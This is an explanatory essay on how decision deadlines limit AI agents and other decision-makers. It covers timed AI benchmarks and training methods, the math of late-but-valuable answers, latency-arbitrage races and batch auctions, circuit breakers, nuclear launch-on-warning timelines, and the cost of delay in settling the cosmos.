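An AI judge sorted 2,326 failed Wall Clock attempts by main cause and attributed 41% to problems with timing. The model thought for too long in 19% of the failures, acted when it should have waited or waited when it should have acted in 13%, and lost track of a change in 9%. In one case of thinking for too long, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted a board game's limit of 10 seconds per move and then spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates.

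Most of the remaining failures were unfinished attempts or mistakes in operating the screen. These shares are approximate because the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was one of the models in the test and could assign only one cause to each failure.

### When the late answers are the valuable ones

*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) shows that if the best answers are also the slowest, a designer can badly misjudge whether reasoning is worthwhile before a deadline by multiplying how good the answers are by how many arrive in time.

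Let π be the share of a model's answers that are valid, meaning that they name an action the agent can take. Among the valid answers, let *T* be 1 if the answer arrives in time and 0 if it is late, and let *v* be how much better it is than the fallback action. Multiplying the averages predicts a gain of $\pi\,\mathbb{E}[T]\,\mathbb{E}[v]$. But the fallback replaces every late answer, so the agent actually gains $\pi\,\mathbb{E}[Tv]$. The difference is

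$$-\pi\,\mathrm{Cov}(T, v)$$

The covariance, Cov(*T*, *v*), measures how far timeliness and value go together. It is negative if the late answers are worth more. Because *T* can only be 0 or 1, the difference also equals

$$\pi\,p\,(1-p)\,(g_\text{late} - g_\text{in time})$$

where *p* is the share of valid answers that arrive in time, and the two *g* terms are the average gains of the late answers and the on-time ones.

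In the paper's small example, all answers are valid and half arrive in time. The on-time answers gain 0.05 on average and the late ones 0.35, so the overall average is 0.2. Multiplying this average by the on-time share predicts a gain of 0.1, but the agent gets only half of 0.05, or 0.025. The prediction is therefore 0.075 too high, and the formula gives the same difference (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075).

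The error disappears if all the answers arrive in time or none do. For a given difference in value, it is largest when half the answers are late.

To see whether this happens in practice, Barazandeh and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, accept or reject simulated laboratory samples based on a few noisy measurements of each. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting a sample earned nothing and incurred a tiny handling charge. If the model answered late, the system rejected the sample.

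The researchers recorded answers to 1,200 decisions under a lenient 60-second limit, then worked out what would have happened with a limit of 2.1 seconds. About 45% of the answers from the model's thinking mode would have arrived in time. Those answers gained 0.051 on average, while the late ones gained 0.251, about five times as much. Multiplying the share of answers that arrived in time by the average gain across all answers gave a predicted gain of 0.073 per decision, but the true figure was 0.023. Comparing only similar decisions reduced the prediction to 0.047, still about twice the true figure.

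This is probably because the hard cases took longest. In 96% of the on-time answers, the model had used no thinking tokens. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens gained 0.53 on average, but none would have arrived within 2.1 seconds. In another test with larger models, Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 2.8 seconds on easy decisions and 7.8 seconds on hard ones. However, it isn't clear from the 1,200 decisions how much of the extra value came from the thinking and how much from the kind of case that prompted it.

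This result can be consistent with the chess result, where slow moves were worse, because the two studies used different measures. Sunde and colleagues compared each move with the best one available, while Barazandeh and colleagues compared each answer with the fallback. In a hard case, the chance of a right answer can be lower even though the gain over doing nothing is bigger.

Changing the fallback can reverse the error. When the researchers scored the same answers as if the system accepted samples by default, multiplying the averages understated the advantage of thinking over answering directly at limits of 4 and 6 seconds. A repeat with 300 new decisions confirmed the original error, but it did not confirm whether thinking or answering directly was better at 2.1 seconds, where direct answers had done better in the main test.

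#### Time lost before and during the thinking

In a separate test, thinking had almost no advantage over answering directly when the limit was 2.1 seconds (0.005 points per decision), but a clear advantage when it was 60 seconds (0.123 points). The clock in that comparison started when the system sent its request to the model. Preparing and spacing out the requests had already taken a median of 4.6 seconds after the measurement became available. When the clock included this delay, the delay alone made at least 96.5% of answers in both modes miss the 2.1-second limit, so a faster model would not have helped.

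Sharing a processor can have a similar effect. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one graphics chip and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56.

| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total output of the chip, tokens per second | 140 | 438 |
| Speed of each thinking answer, tokens per second | 35.8 | 17.4 |
| Average wait before the first token | 2.1 s | 10.0 s |
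| Thinking answers ready within 45 seconds | 79.2% | 1.4% |

With 56 requests instead of 8, the chip did three times as much work, but almost none of the thinking answers were ready in time. An operator who measured only total output would have seen this as an improvement. The maximum length of an answer is its generation speed multiplied by the time left after the first token. That allowed about 1,500 tokens with 8 requests but only about 600 with 56, when a typical thinking answer needed about 1,260. Direct answers were only seven tokens long, and all of them arrived in time.

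#### Choosing a model for the deadline

The best model also changes with the time limit. On a set of 480 decisions that included more hard cases than usual, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved an average value of 0.454 per decision when answers counted no matter how late they came. With a limit of 2.1 seconds, its average fell to 0.047, while the quicker Claude Sonnet 5.5, answering almost directly, averaged 0.284. With limits of 4 seconds or more, a version of Opus with faster output did best.

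An agent can also hedge by requesting a quick answer and a thoughtful one at the same time, then using the thoughtful one if it arrives before the deadline. Barazandeh and colleagues applied this rule to recorded answers at five time limits. On average, it gained 0.008 points per decision over whichever mode was better at each limit, at 1.78 times the price of requesting only the thoughtful answer. A live trial was inconclusive. Unlike AgileThinker, this method does not use reasoning that is unfinished at the deadline.

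### Can agents learn to decide in time?

The models in these tests learned to reason mainly on problems with no time limit, so some of their difficulty with deadlines may come from lack of practice. Two studies from 2026 tried to give models that practice.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealtimeBench, a different benchmark from Tang's Realtime-Bench. It has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, and scores progress from 0 to 100. The paper compares GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model that took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of actions in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types when the games were paused, but averaged 1.5 to Jev's 13.5 when they were running.

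In their method, TORSI, the slow model teaches Jev between games. It studies Jev's failures, tries other moves from saved positions, and writes short instructions, such as to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev then plays alone with the instructions. Pan and colleagues kept a new set of instructions only if it raised Jev's score on separate practice tasks.

After two rounds, Jev's average on unseen tasks had risen from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six types of game. The gains depended on practice. In a one-round comparison, Jev scored 13.1 with instructions that the teacher wrote without trying anything out, and 19.4 with the full method. Working out rules before the window opens in this way requires a situation that someone can replay, so it would be much harder to do for an emergency that happens once.

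The same instructions also helped three other models. StartLux 4B, a small model, improved the most, from an average of 12.2 to 25.1, mostly because its score in one game, Temple, rose from 2 to 65. A larger version of StartLux improved on average but got worse at two games. Even the best averages were about a quarter of the way to the benchmark's targets.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on versions of the games Frogger and Snake that kept running instead of pausing while it reasoned. The model received each new state of the game in the middle of its reasoning, and the clock sped up gradually during training.

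The table shows how much each part added in Snake on the fastest clock, which allowed 50 tokens between updates. The highest possible score is 1.

| Training | Familiar tasks | New task |
|---|---|---|
| In paused games | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| In running games | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| + new observations during reasoning | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| + gradually faster clock | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Most of the improvement came from practicing against a running clock. Speeding up the clock gradually helped a lot on familiar tasks but added little on the new task at this speed. New observations were most useful when the clock was slower, perhaps because the model had time to revise its decision.

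Full training considerably reduced how much score the model lost when it had less time to think, at least in these games. When the game updated every 50 tokens instead of every 400, the model trained only in paused games lost at least 97% of its score. The fully trained model lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on new ones. A version of AgileThinker built on the paused-game model lost 60% on familiar tasks and 52% on new ones, and scored much lower overall.

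Training also changed how the models failed. On a new Frogger task with the fastest clock, the model trained in paused games never made a bad move, but a car hit it every time while it was thinking. Another model, trained to act within a fixed token limit, never lost through delay but lost 76% of its games through bad moves. The fully trained model lost 19% of games through delay and 12% through bad moves, and won 69%. It had evidently learned to vary how long it thought, which a fixed limit can't do. On the slowest clock, the model with the fixed limit did slightly better, winning 97% of games against the fully trained model's 95%.

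Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model, in two-dimensional games with a few possible moves. Their method also requires controlling how fast the world runs during training, which is possible in a simulator but not in a hospital or on a road.

### What toy games and synthetic tasks leave out

The score in a timed game depends on the speed its designers chose. Kimi-K3 completed 24% of the Realtime-Bench tasks at 64 tokens per second and 58% at 128, and neither speed is the standard for the real world. A faster server can therefore make a low score out of date even if the model's judgement has not improved. Rankings within one benchmark are more reliable than scores, but they can also change with the speed.

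Most of these experiments also shorten the other parts of the time budget. RealtimeBench gives the models a written description of the game, so they spend no time interpreting images. Realtime-Bench doesn't count the time needed to carry out a click. These choices may hide large delays, since preparing the requests used up the whole window in one of the laboratory study's tests.

The researchers used synthetic laboratory decisions so that they could calculate the exact value of every answer. That calculation would also make the decisions better than any language model, so nobody would need a model for this task. The study proves that multiplying averages can mislead and shows this happening with real models. It can't show how often late answers are the valuable ones in a working laboratory, where one decision also affects the next.

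Games have clear rules and a score, and failing usually means only having to start again. They can't show how an agent would trade speed against accuracy when an error is irreversible, when people disagree about what counts as success, or when nobody has said that a decision is due. The professional chess games had high stakes for the players, but even there a clock showed exactly how much time was left.

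## Which problems suffer most from a short window?

In the timed experiments, Kimi-K3 lost more than half of its successes when the researchers cut its speed from 128 tokens per second to 64, while Gemini 3.8 Flash lost almost none. Problems differ in the same way, and a little less time can ruin one decision without making another any worse.

*Deadline sensitivity* measures this. It is the change in the expected value of the outcome, *V*, for each unit by which the window, *W*, gets longer or shorter:

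$$S = \frac{dV}{dW}$$

To see what makes it large, suppose the agent has a probability *P*(*W*) of reaching the right decision before the window closes. The outcome is then worth *G*. Otherwise the agent ends up with a wrong action or the fallback, worth *L*. The expected value is $L + (G-L)P(W)$, so

$$S = (G - L)\,P'(W)$$

Sensitivity is high if a lot depends on the decision and the chance of getting it right is still rising quickly when the window closes. If the agent would have stopped thinking before then, a slightly shorter window does no harm and *S* is zero.

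### What keeps the chance of success rising

The most direct factor is how steeply the performance profile is still rising at the deadline. In the worked example, where quality is $1 - e^{-t/10}$, another second adds about 0.035 after 10 seconds of thought but only 0.002 after 40. In chess, a player who only has to recapture a piece loses nothing by having 10 seconds instead of 20, while a player choosing between several quiet plans may still be changing their mind when time runs out.

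Lost time is hard to make up for when a problem has a long critical path, meaning a long chain of steps that must be done in order. If a search party has 20% less time to look through a building, 25% more searchers can make up for it. But a treasure hunt with 20 clues, where each clue takes 3 minutes to solve and leads to the next, takes an hour. If the players have only 59 minutes, they won't find the treasure, however many people join in.

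A short window also does more harm when the relevant facts are far apart. For example, a pharmacist with 25 minutes to check a prescription can wait for a record they need from a hospital that takes 20 minutes to reply. If the pharmacist has only 19 minutes, the record will arrive too late. The same cut would hardly matter if the record were already on the pharmacist's screen.

Needing everyone's agreement makes the decision depend on the slowest participant. Suppose a company asks 50 regional offices to vote, and each has a 99% chance of replying in time. All 50 reply with probability $0.99^{50}$, or 61%. If a shorter window lowers each office's chance to 95%, the figure drops to 8%. A rule that needs only 26 votes in favour would still almost always get enough replies. (Distant parts of one mind can avoid the wait by dividing up their authority in advance, at the price of some waste or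 disagreement.)

Preparation lets people do their thinking before the window opens. Hotel staff who have rehearsed a fire evacuation need a few seconds to start it, so they lose little if they have one minute to decide instead of five. The same staff might need all five minutes for a chemical smell that nobody recognises, because they would have to work out what it is and which way to send the guests.

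### What makes a mistake more harmful

The remaining two causes act through *G* − *L*. The worse the fallback, the more each minute of useful thought is worth. A gardener and a commercial grower may have the same evening and the same forecasts to decide whether to cover their plants against frost. If the gardener would lose £20 of plants and the grower £200,000, an extra hour is worth 10,000 times as much to the grower.

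Irreversible actions suffer more from a short window because later thinking can't repair a mistake. An editor can change a poor headline on a news website in the morning, but not in the printed paper. If a later correction would remove a share *r* of the harm from a mistake, only 1 − *r* of that harm is still at stake. A correction that removes 90% of the harm therefore makes that part of the sensitivity to a short window a tenth as large.

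Sandberg adds that choosing quickly can rule out later choices, for example by using up a resource or releasing information, even though later choices would usually rest on better evidence. But an action can be irreversible without having a deadline. A museum unsure whether to restore a painting can wait another year if the paint is stable. Irreversibility is most troublesome when waiting also does lasting damage.

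Because the stakes multiply the steepness, a problem can be extreme on one and still have a low sensitivity.

### Problems that a shorter window barely affects

For many problems *P*′ is close to zero because the window is so long or so short that a small change in its length hardly matters. The table uses the example of a search with a constant chance of success per second. It compares windows with the average time the search needs, and shows how much of the chance of success is lost if the window is 10% shorter.

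| Window ÷ average time needed | Chance of success | Lost if the window is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.9 points |
| 1 | 63% | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 99% | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 99.995% | less than 0.01 points |

The loss is greatest when the window is about as long as the problem usually takes. Someone with ten minutes to add up a restaurant bill is near the bottom of the table, and someone with an hour to guess a long forgotten password is near the top, so both lose little. The password guesser loses a tenth of a tiny chance, which could still matter if the password protects a fortune.

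Faster hardware moves a problem down the table. Sandberg dates one such move to 2006, when computers became fast enough to drive a car in natural surroundings. Well before then, slightly more time for each driving decision would not have helped much.

### When the agent is waiting for data

In a third group of problems, extra thinking hardly helps because the agent lacks evidence. Sandberg argues that an agent can decide only once it is certain enough that something has triggered the decision. Acting sooner means acting on less information. The real limit on decision speed may therefore be how much uncertainty the agent can accept.

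A light sensor shows how this works. Suppose it receives 1,000 photons per second on average, arriving at random. After one second its estimate of the brightness has a typical error of about 3%, and after a hundredth of a second, when about 10 photons have arrived, 32%. In general, if photons arrive at a rate *I*, the time needed to reach a relative error $\varepsilon$ is

$$t = \frac{1}{I\varepsilon^2}$$

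An agent needs a tenth of a second to reduce its error to 10%, and 10 seconds to reduce it to 1%. A faster processor wouldn't shorten these times, but a larger lens would, because it would collect more photons per second.

Computing speed doesn't affect such a decision, but the length of the window may. The sensor collects about 1,000 fewer photons for each second cut from its window. The length stops mattering only if the decisive fact will arrive after the deadline in any case, as when someone bets on a coin that will be tossed after betting closes. The simulated earthquake on the San Andreas fault fell between these two cases, because people willing to act on a less certain forecast could be warned much sooner.

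Does acceptable uncertainty also set the pace when computing is slow, as it once was in weather forecasting?

The grower has to decide by 6 p.m. whether to cover the crop. A forecast that takes 10 hours to compute has to start from observations made at 8 a.m. A computer ten times as fast can start at 5 p.m., with observations nine hours fresher. One 60 times faster still can start at 5.59 p.m., a gain of only 59 minutes.

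When the calculation takes 10 hours, computing is the bottleneck, and the grower's tolerance for error doesn't fully explain the delay. A faster computer could help the grower greatly even if they were unwilling to accept any more uncertainty. Once the calculation takes only a minute, almost all further gains have to come from better observations. This fits Sandberg's more cautious claim that computing was sometimes the slow part in the past, and that slow information will probably matter more as computers get faster.

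Chess is a clearer counterexample, because all the relevant facts are on the board from the start and grandmasters still play worse in blitz. If uncertainty means missing evidence, the claim holds for earthquakes but not for chess. If it also includes what a player hasn't yet worked out, the claim covers chess, but then it means little more than that people stop thinking when their answer is good enough.

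### When a rival sets the deadline

In a race, the window closes when the fastest competitor acts, so an improvement by one competitor shortens it for all the others. By contrast, a railway that buys a faster computer doesn't shorten the time before an earthquake arrives.

Financial markets have the shortest such windows measured in detail. Shares, funds and futures contracts that follow the same index should move together. When one price changes, traders' existing offers for the others are briefly out of date, and whoever reaches them first can make a profit. Profiting this way is called *latency arbitrage*, and it depends on being first rather than on knowing something others don't.

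Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract on the S&P 500 index and a fund that tracks the same index. The median opportunity to profit from a price gap between the two lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed. Traders had shortened the window, but the median opportunity was just as profitable. By a later account, this trade was worth about $75 million a year.

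Ordinary market data leaves out the losers of these races, because an order that arrives too late changes nothing. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or to cancel an offer. They counted an average of 537 races a day for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies. The most common winning margin was between 5 and 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds.

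These margins were so small that the computers at the exchange's entrance sometimes determined the result. In about 4% of races, the first message to arrive did not win.

The races in one of these shares took a total of 0.043 seconds per day but accounted for about 22% of the value traded. Six firms won 82% of the races. An average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues, extrapolating from London, estimated that latency arbitrage in the world's share markets is worth about $5 billion a year.

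In high-speed trading, a delay of 10 microseconds can turn a win into a loss, but an extra 10 microseconds is too short for any useful thinking. The firm therefore has to prepare its response in advance, and it spends its money on cables, microwave links and space next to the exchange's computers to reduce delay.

#### Where to put the computer

If a trade involves two distant exchanges, the best place for the computer may be at neither. The computer receives both prices, compares them, and sends an order back to each exchange. Light takes 67 milliseconds to travel between opposite points on the Earth's surface. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2010), in *Relativistic statistical arbitrage*, looked for the best place to exploit a temporary gap between two related prices.

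Suppose a signal takes a time $\tau$ to travel between the exchanges, and the two prices return to their normal relationship at rates $a_x$ and $a_y$. Under simplifying assumptions about how prices fluctuate, the best distance from exchange *x*, measured in travel time, is

$$t_x = \tau\,\frac{a_y}{a_x + a_y}$$

If prices at *x* and *y* return to normal equally fast, the computer should be halfway between them. If prices at *x* return to normal three times as fast as at *y*, the computer should be a quarter of the way from *x* to *y*, because delay does more harm at *x*. Wissner-Gross and Freer mapped the best sites for every pair among 52 major exchanges. Some are in places with little infrastructure. Science News' *Trading places* mentions an empty lot in Uzbekistan and a barge off southern Chile.

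Instead of using the barge, a trader could put one computer at each exchange and give both the same plan. Wissner-Gross and Freer acknowledge that two such computers could imitate any strategy fixed in advance. But they argue that neither exchange could verify in time that the trader's purchases at one end offset the sales at the other, so both would demand more capital as security. The advantage of being in the middle therefore depends on financial rules as well as the speed of light.

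In many of these trades, price gaps close slowly enough to give traders plenty of time. For shares listed in two countries, a gap takes one to five days to halve. Traders hurry because of brief price fluctuations and competition from other traders.

#### Why everyone buys speed

Each firm has a good reason to buy speed even if all of them would be richer without it. Imagine two equally fast firms that share a prize of £100 million a year. An upgrade costs £30 million a year and lets a firm win every race against a slower rival. The table gives one firm's annual profit in millions of pounds.

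| | Rival doesn't upgrade | Rival upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Firm doesn't upgrade | £50m | £0 |
| Firm upgrades | £70m | £20m |

Upgrading is better whatever the rival does. But once both have upgraded, each wins as often as before and is £30 million worse off. They then face the same choice with the next generation of equipment.

The money comes from other investors. A firm that posts offers to buy and sell expects to lose money to faster traders on some of them, so it sets a wider gap between its buying and selling prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the loss at about 0.005% of the value traded outside races.

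These figures don't show that all spending on speed is waste. Aquilina and colleagues note that trading became much cheaper as computers replaced people on the trading floor, though most of that improvement seems to have come by the mid-2000s, before microseconds mattered. Sandberg expects overspending particularly where the winner takes everything, because it may then be rational for a firm to run inefficiently fast until its slower competitors leave.

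Races can also make it irrational to check the facts. In 2013 the Israeli military tweeted about the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and oil prices jumped. Sandberg points out that double-checking takes too long in such a market. Once prices have started to move, a trader who knows the truth may lose money by acting only on that knowledge.

#### Batch auctions

Firms can't easily end this race by themselves, but an exchange can change its rules. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges replace one-by-one order processing with *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange collects all the orders that arrive during, say, a tenth of a second and carries out the compatible ones at a single price.

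Suppose one firm is 10 microseconds faster than another, and news arrives at a random moment. The advantage matters only if an auction closes in the 10 microseconds between the arrival of their orders. With auctions every tenth of a second, that happens once in 10,000 times. Otherwise, both orders enter the same auction, where the firms have to compete on price. The slower firm also has time to withdraw an outdated offer.

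The investor's order waits 50 milliseconds on average. A longer interval would protect slower firms even better but would make everyone wait longer.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of immediate trading by 17%. They divided the loss to faster traders by the average cost of a trade, which was just over 0.03%. The estimate comes from the British data, not from an exchange's trial of the new rules.

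Taiwan's stock exchange provides some direct evidence because it made the opposite change, replacing batch auctions with continuous trading in March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) found that losses to better-informed or faster traders increased substantially, as the theory predicts, but other trading costs fell, partly offsetting the increase. Trading volume rose, probably because of latency arbitrage.

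The World Federation of Exchanges' *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?* reports that most market observers expect continuous trading to produce narrower margins and more accurate prices. The federation isn't a neutral source, because it represents exchanges, which sell fast connections and data feeds. Still, the Taiwanese result doesn't show that batch auctions are better in every respect, and Indriawan and colleagues describe market design as a balancing act.

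#### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker gives people back much more time, because it stops trading for minutes or longer after a large fall in prices. They can then find out what has happened before they decide whether to sell.

A circuit breaker's trading halt is itself a deadline, because traders who fear being unable to sell during the halt have a reason to sell just before it starts. This pushes prices towards the limit that triggers it. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found this "magnet effect" in a mathematical model, and market data supported it. Prices became much more volatile as the market approached the limit. In their model, a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall.

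China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 with a limit of 5%, tighter than the American one. It stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities then abolished it, according to MIT Sloan. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, concluded that the halts delayed price adjustment without stabilising the market. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* partly contradicts this, having found no magnet effect between China's lower limit, which paused trading, and its higher one, which closed the market for the day, but four days of data are too few to settle the matter.

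Even regulators who keep such pauses disagree about how long they should last. TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity* reports that Taiwan's exchange has shortened its cooling-off periods after investors complained that they couldn't adjust their holdings during a sell-off. Analysts warned that the change could cause bigger price swings.

Batch auctions create less of a rush because they happen all the time, whatever prices do, and nobody can be shut out for more than a fraction of a second. They also help people less, because a person can't read a news report in a tenth of a second.

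### Missile warning

A president's decision about how to respond to an incoming nuclear attack combines most of the factors that make a problem sensitive to a short window. A missile launched from the other side of the world reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in about 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*.

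For an American president who wants the option of firing land-based missiles before the attack destroys them, several steps have to fit into that time:

- *Detection.* In the timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, a satellite sees the missile's hot exhaust about one minute after launch.
- *Confirmation.* Radar on the ground has to check what the satellite saw. The journalist Annie Jacobsen puts this at eight or nine minutes after launch, as Dagens' *What happens in the first minutes after a nuclear missile launch* reports.
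- *Conference.* The president joins an emergency call with senior officials, which the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, describes as the procedure after an apparent attack. Commanders explain the options, and the president chooses one.
- *Launch.* Planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch sequence, according to War on the Rocks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives two minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for those on submarines.

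Estimates of how much time the president has left vary. The Congressional Research Service (2021) reports less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Jacobsen puts it at six minutes, according to New Politics' *President has six minutes to decide on nuclear war launch*, and a Nuclear Threat Initiative timeline leaves two or three at best. The estimates probably differ because they allow different amounts of time for checking the warning and for the launch itself.

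If a missile's flight takes 30 minutes and the president has 8 of them to decide, the other steps take 22. Shortening the flight by 3 minutes, or 10%, would then cut the thinking time by more than a third. With a 15-minute flight from a nearby submarine, the president would have no time to think unless the other steps became much faster. The 5-minute flight between Islamabad and Delhi would leave even less time for those steps and a decision.

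#### The cost of each error

Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, but if the president waits during a real attack, the country could lose its land-based missiles and perhaps its ability to respond.

Let *H* be the harm from launching on a false alarm, and *w* the additional harm from waiting if the attack is real. If *p* is the probability that it is real, waiting is worse only when $pw$ exceeds $(1-p)H$, or

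$$p > \frac{H}{H + w}$$

With *H* at 100 units and *w* at 25, the president should be at least 80% sure before launching. If *w* is only 1, the threshold rises to 99%.

A single alarm can fall far short of that. Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year the chance of a real surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a false alarm reaching the president is 1 in 10. After one alarm, the odds are 100 to 1 against a real attack. If a second sensor would confirm a false alarm only once in 100 times, its confirmation makes the odds even. Confirmation from a third such sensor would make the president 99% sure the attack is real.

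So this decision is limited largely by data, and a few minutes for another independent check can matter more than faster thinking. The calculation assumes that the sensors don't share a fault. In a severe crisis, a real attack would also be more likely from the start, so the same alarms would be stronger evidence for launching.

No later thinking can correct the mistake. The order can't be withdrawn after a false alarm, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

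#### Forces that survive the attack

The 30-minute limit exists because the attack may destroy the missiles needed to retaliate. Submarines at sea are much harder to destroy, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. The Congressional Research Service (2020) notes that the president could therefore decide to delay the response. In the formula, surviving forces make *w* smaller, so the president can require more certainty before retaliating. They also move the deadline for retaliation from before the incoming missiles land to some time after, when it is clear whether the attack was real.

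This works only if someone who can give the order also survives. The Arms Control Association describes the American command and communication system as acutely vulnerable, which is one reason for keeping a quick response possible. Better-protected command posts may therefore add as much thinking time as more submarines would.

In 1968 the US Strategic Air Command considered firing on warning the best military answer to missiles from Soviet submarines, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2019). Having that option can also deter an attack, because an opponent who expects to destroy the missiles on the ground has more reason to strike. Giving it up could therefore make a real attack more likely. The threshold calculation leaves this out because it starts with the alarm.

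Some argue that a president who couldn't launch in haste would have to wait for clearer information, while others reply that the ability isn't dangerous in itself, since a president can always choose to wait (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The rules do allow waiting, but a president with minutes to decide may not resist the pressure to use the missiles before losing them. Congress asked for a study of ways to extend the decision time, and in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues weigh concerns about false warnings against concerns about pressure on the United States after an opponent has used nuclear weapons.

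#### Giving up agreement to save time

American rules let the president decide alone whether to launch nuclear weapons, which removes one source of delay. According to the opening statement at a 2017 hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, "there is no time for debate" when missiles are on their way. The same rule applies to a first strike, even if there are days to discuss it.

The case for haste is much weaker for a first strike. Dumbacher, of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that reformers now focus on preventing an unwise one. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), proposes that the president consult congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons first, with exceptions such as a truly imminent attack. Such a rule would require agreement only when the window is long. The exception is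 its weak point, because in most versions the person who wants to act quickly would also judge whether the danger is imminent.

### Seven cases compared

The table scores each cause of sensitivity from 0 (absent or slight) to 2 (strong). The scores are rough judgements. Adding up a row would be misleading, because the stakes multiply the other factors.

| Case | Steep at the deadline | Long critical path | Distant facts | Agreement needed | Hard to prepare | Costly fallback | Irreversible action |
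|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a car journey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Covering a crop, with a 10-hour forecast | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Firing an airbag | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Choosing a move in blitz chess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Winning one trading race | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spending a budget shared by the Earth and the Moon | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
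| Launching on a missile warning | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The trading race has one of the steepest deadlines in the table, but only about £2 depends on it, so a single lost race hardly matters. The airbag's designers have removed nearly every cause that thinking in advance can remove, and the remaining causes are mostly physical. In the missile case, some of the scores depend on policy. Submarines and command posts that can survive an attack would lower the steepness and fallback scores, and a duty to consult would raise the agreement score.

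## How long are the windows for decisions that shape the far future?

A president facing a missile warning has minutes to decide, but a civilisation deciding how to settle other galaxies could take millions of years if nature alone set the deadline. The actual window may be much shorter, because the civilisation could destroy itself first, or one group could act before the rest have decided.

### What delay costs when nature sets the clock

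The loss from delay looks enormous when counted in lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours and has roughly $10^{13}$ stars. Bostrom assumed that advanced technology could get $10^{42}$ computing operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes $10^{17}$ per second. That is enough for $10^{38}$ minds at once, so a century's delay loses about $10^{38}$ lives of a hundred years each. Dividing by the 3.2 billion seconds in a century gives $3 \times 10^{28}$ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to $10^{29}$. If people stay biological, with 10 billion around each star, the loss is still more than 10 trillion lives per second.

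This seems to be an argument for haste, but Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Delay loses a small share of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose the stars stay usable for *L* years and the civilisation has a probability *p* of surviving to use them. Raising *p* by one percentage point makes up for a delay of *d* years if

$$(p + 0.01)(L - d) = pL \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{0.01L}{p + 0.01}$$

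If *L* is a billion years, *d* is at least 10 million years, which matches Bostrom's figure. If the civilisation starts with only a 50% chance of survival, *d* is almost 20 million.

Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light years away. This radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one in 5 billion, or about 3 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach.

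A thousand-year delay therefore loses about one part in 5.5 million, or 3,000 to 4,000 galaxies. The other rows of the table are Ord's figures.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but our own group of 55 |

A thousand years of engineering would make up for the loss if it made ships faster by one part in 16 million, because the volume they can reach grows with the cube of their speed. These figures assume that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Ord warns that they may not hold if that model is wrong.

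Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the receding galaxies don't justify a rush, because the relative loss is what matters. That is right when waiting would gain a share of the whole future, for example by lowering the risk of extinction. But 3,000 galaxies is still not a small loss in absolute terms, so a civilisation that could launch a thousand years earlier with no extra risk and no loss of quality should do so.

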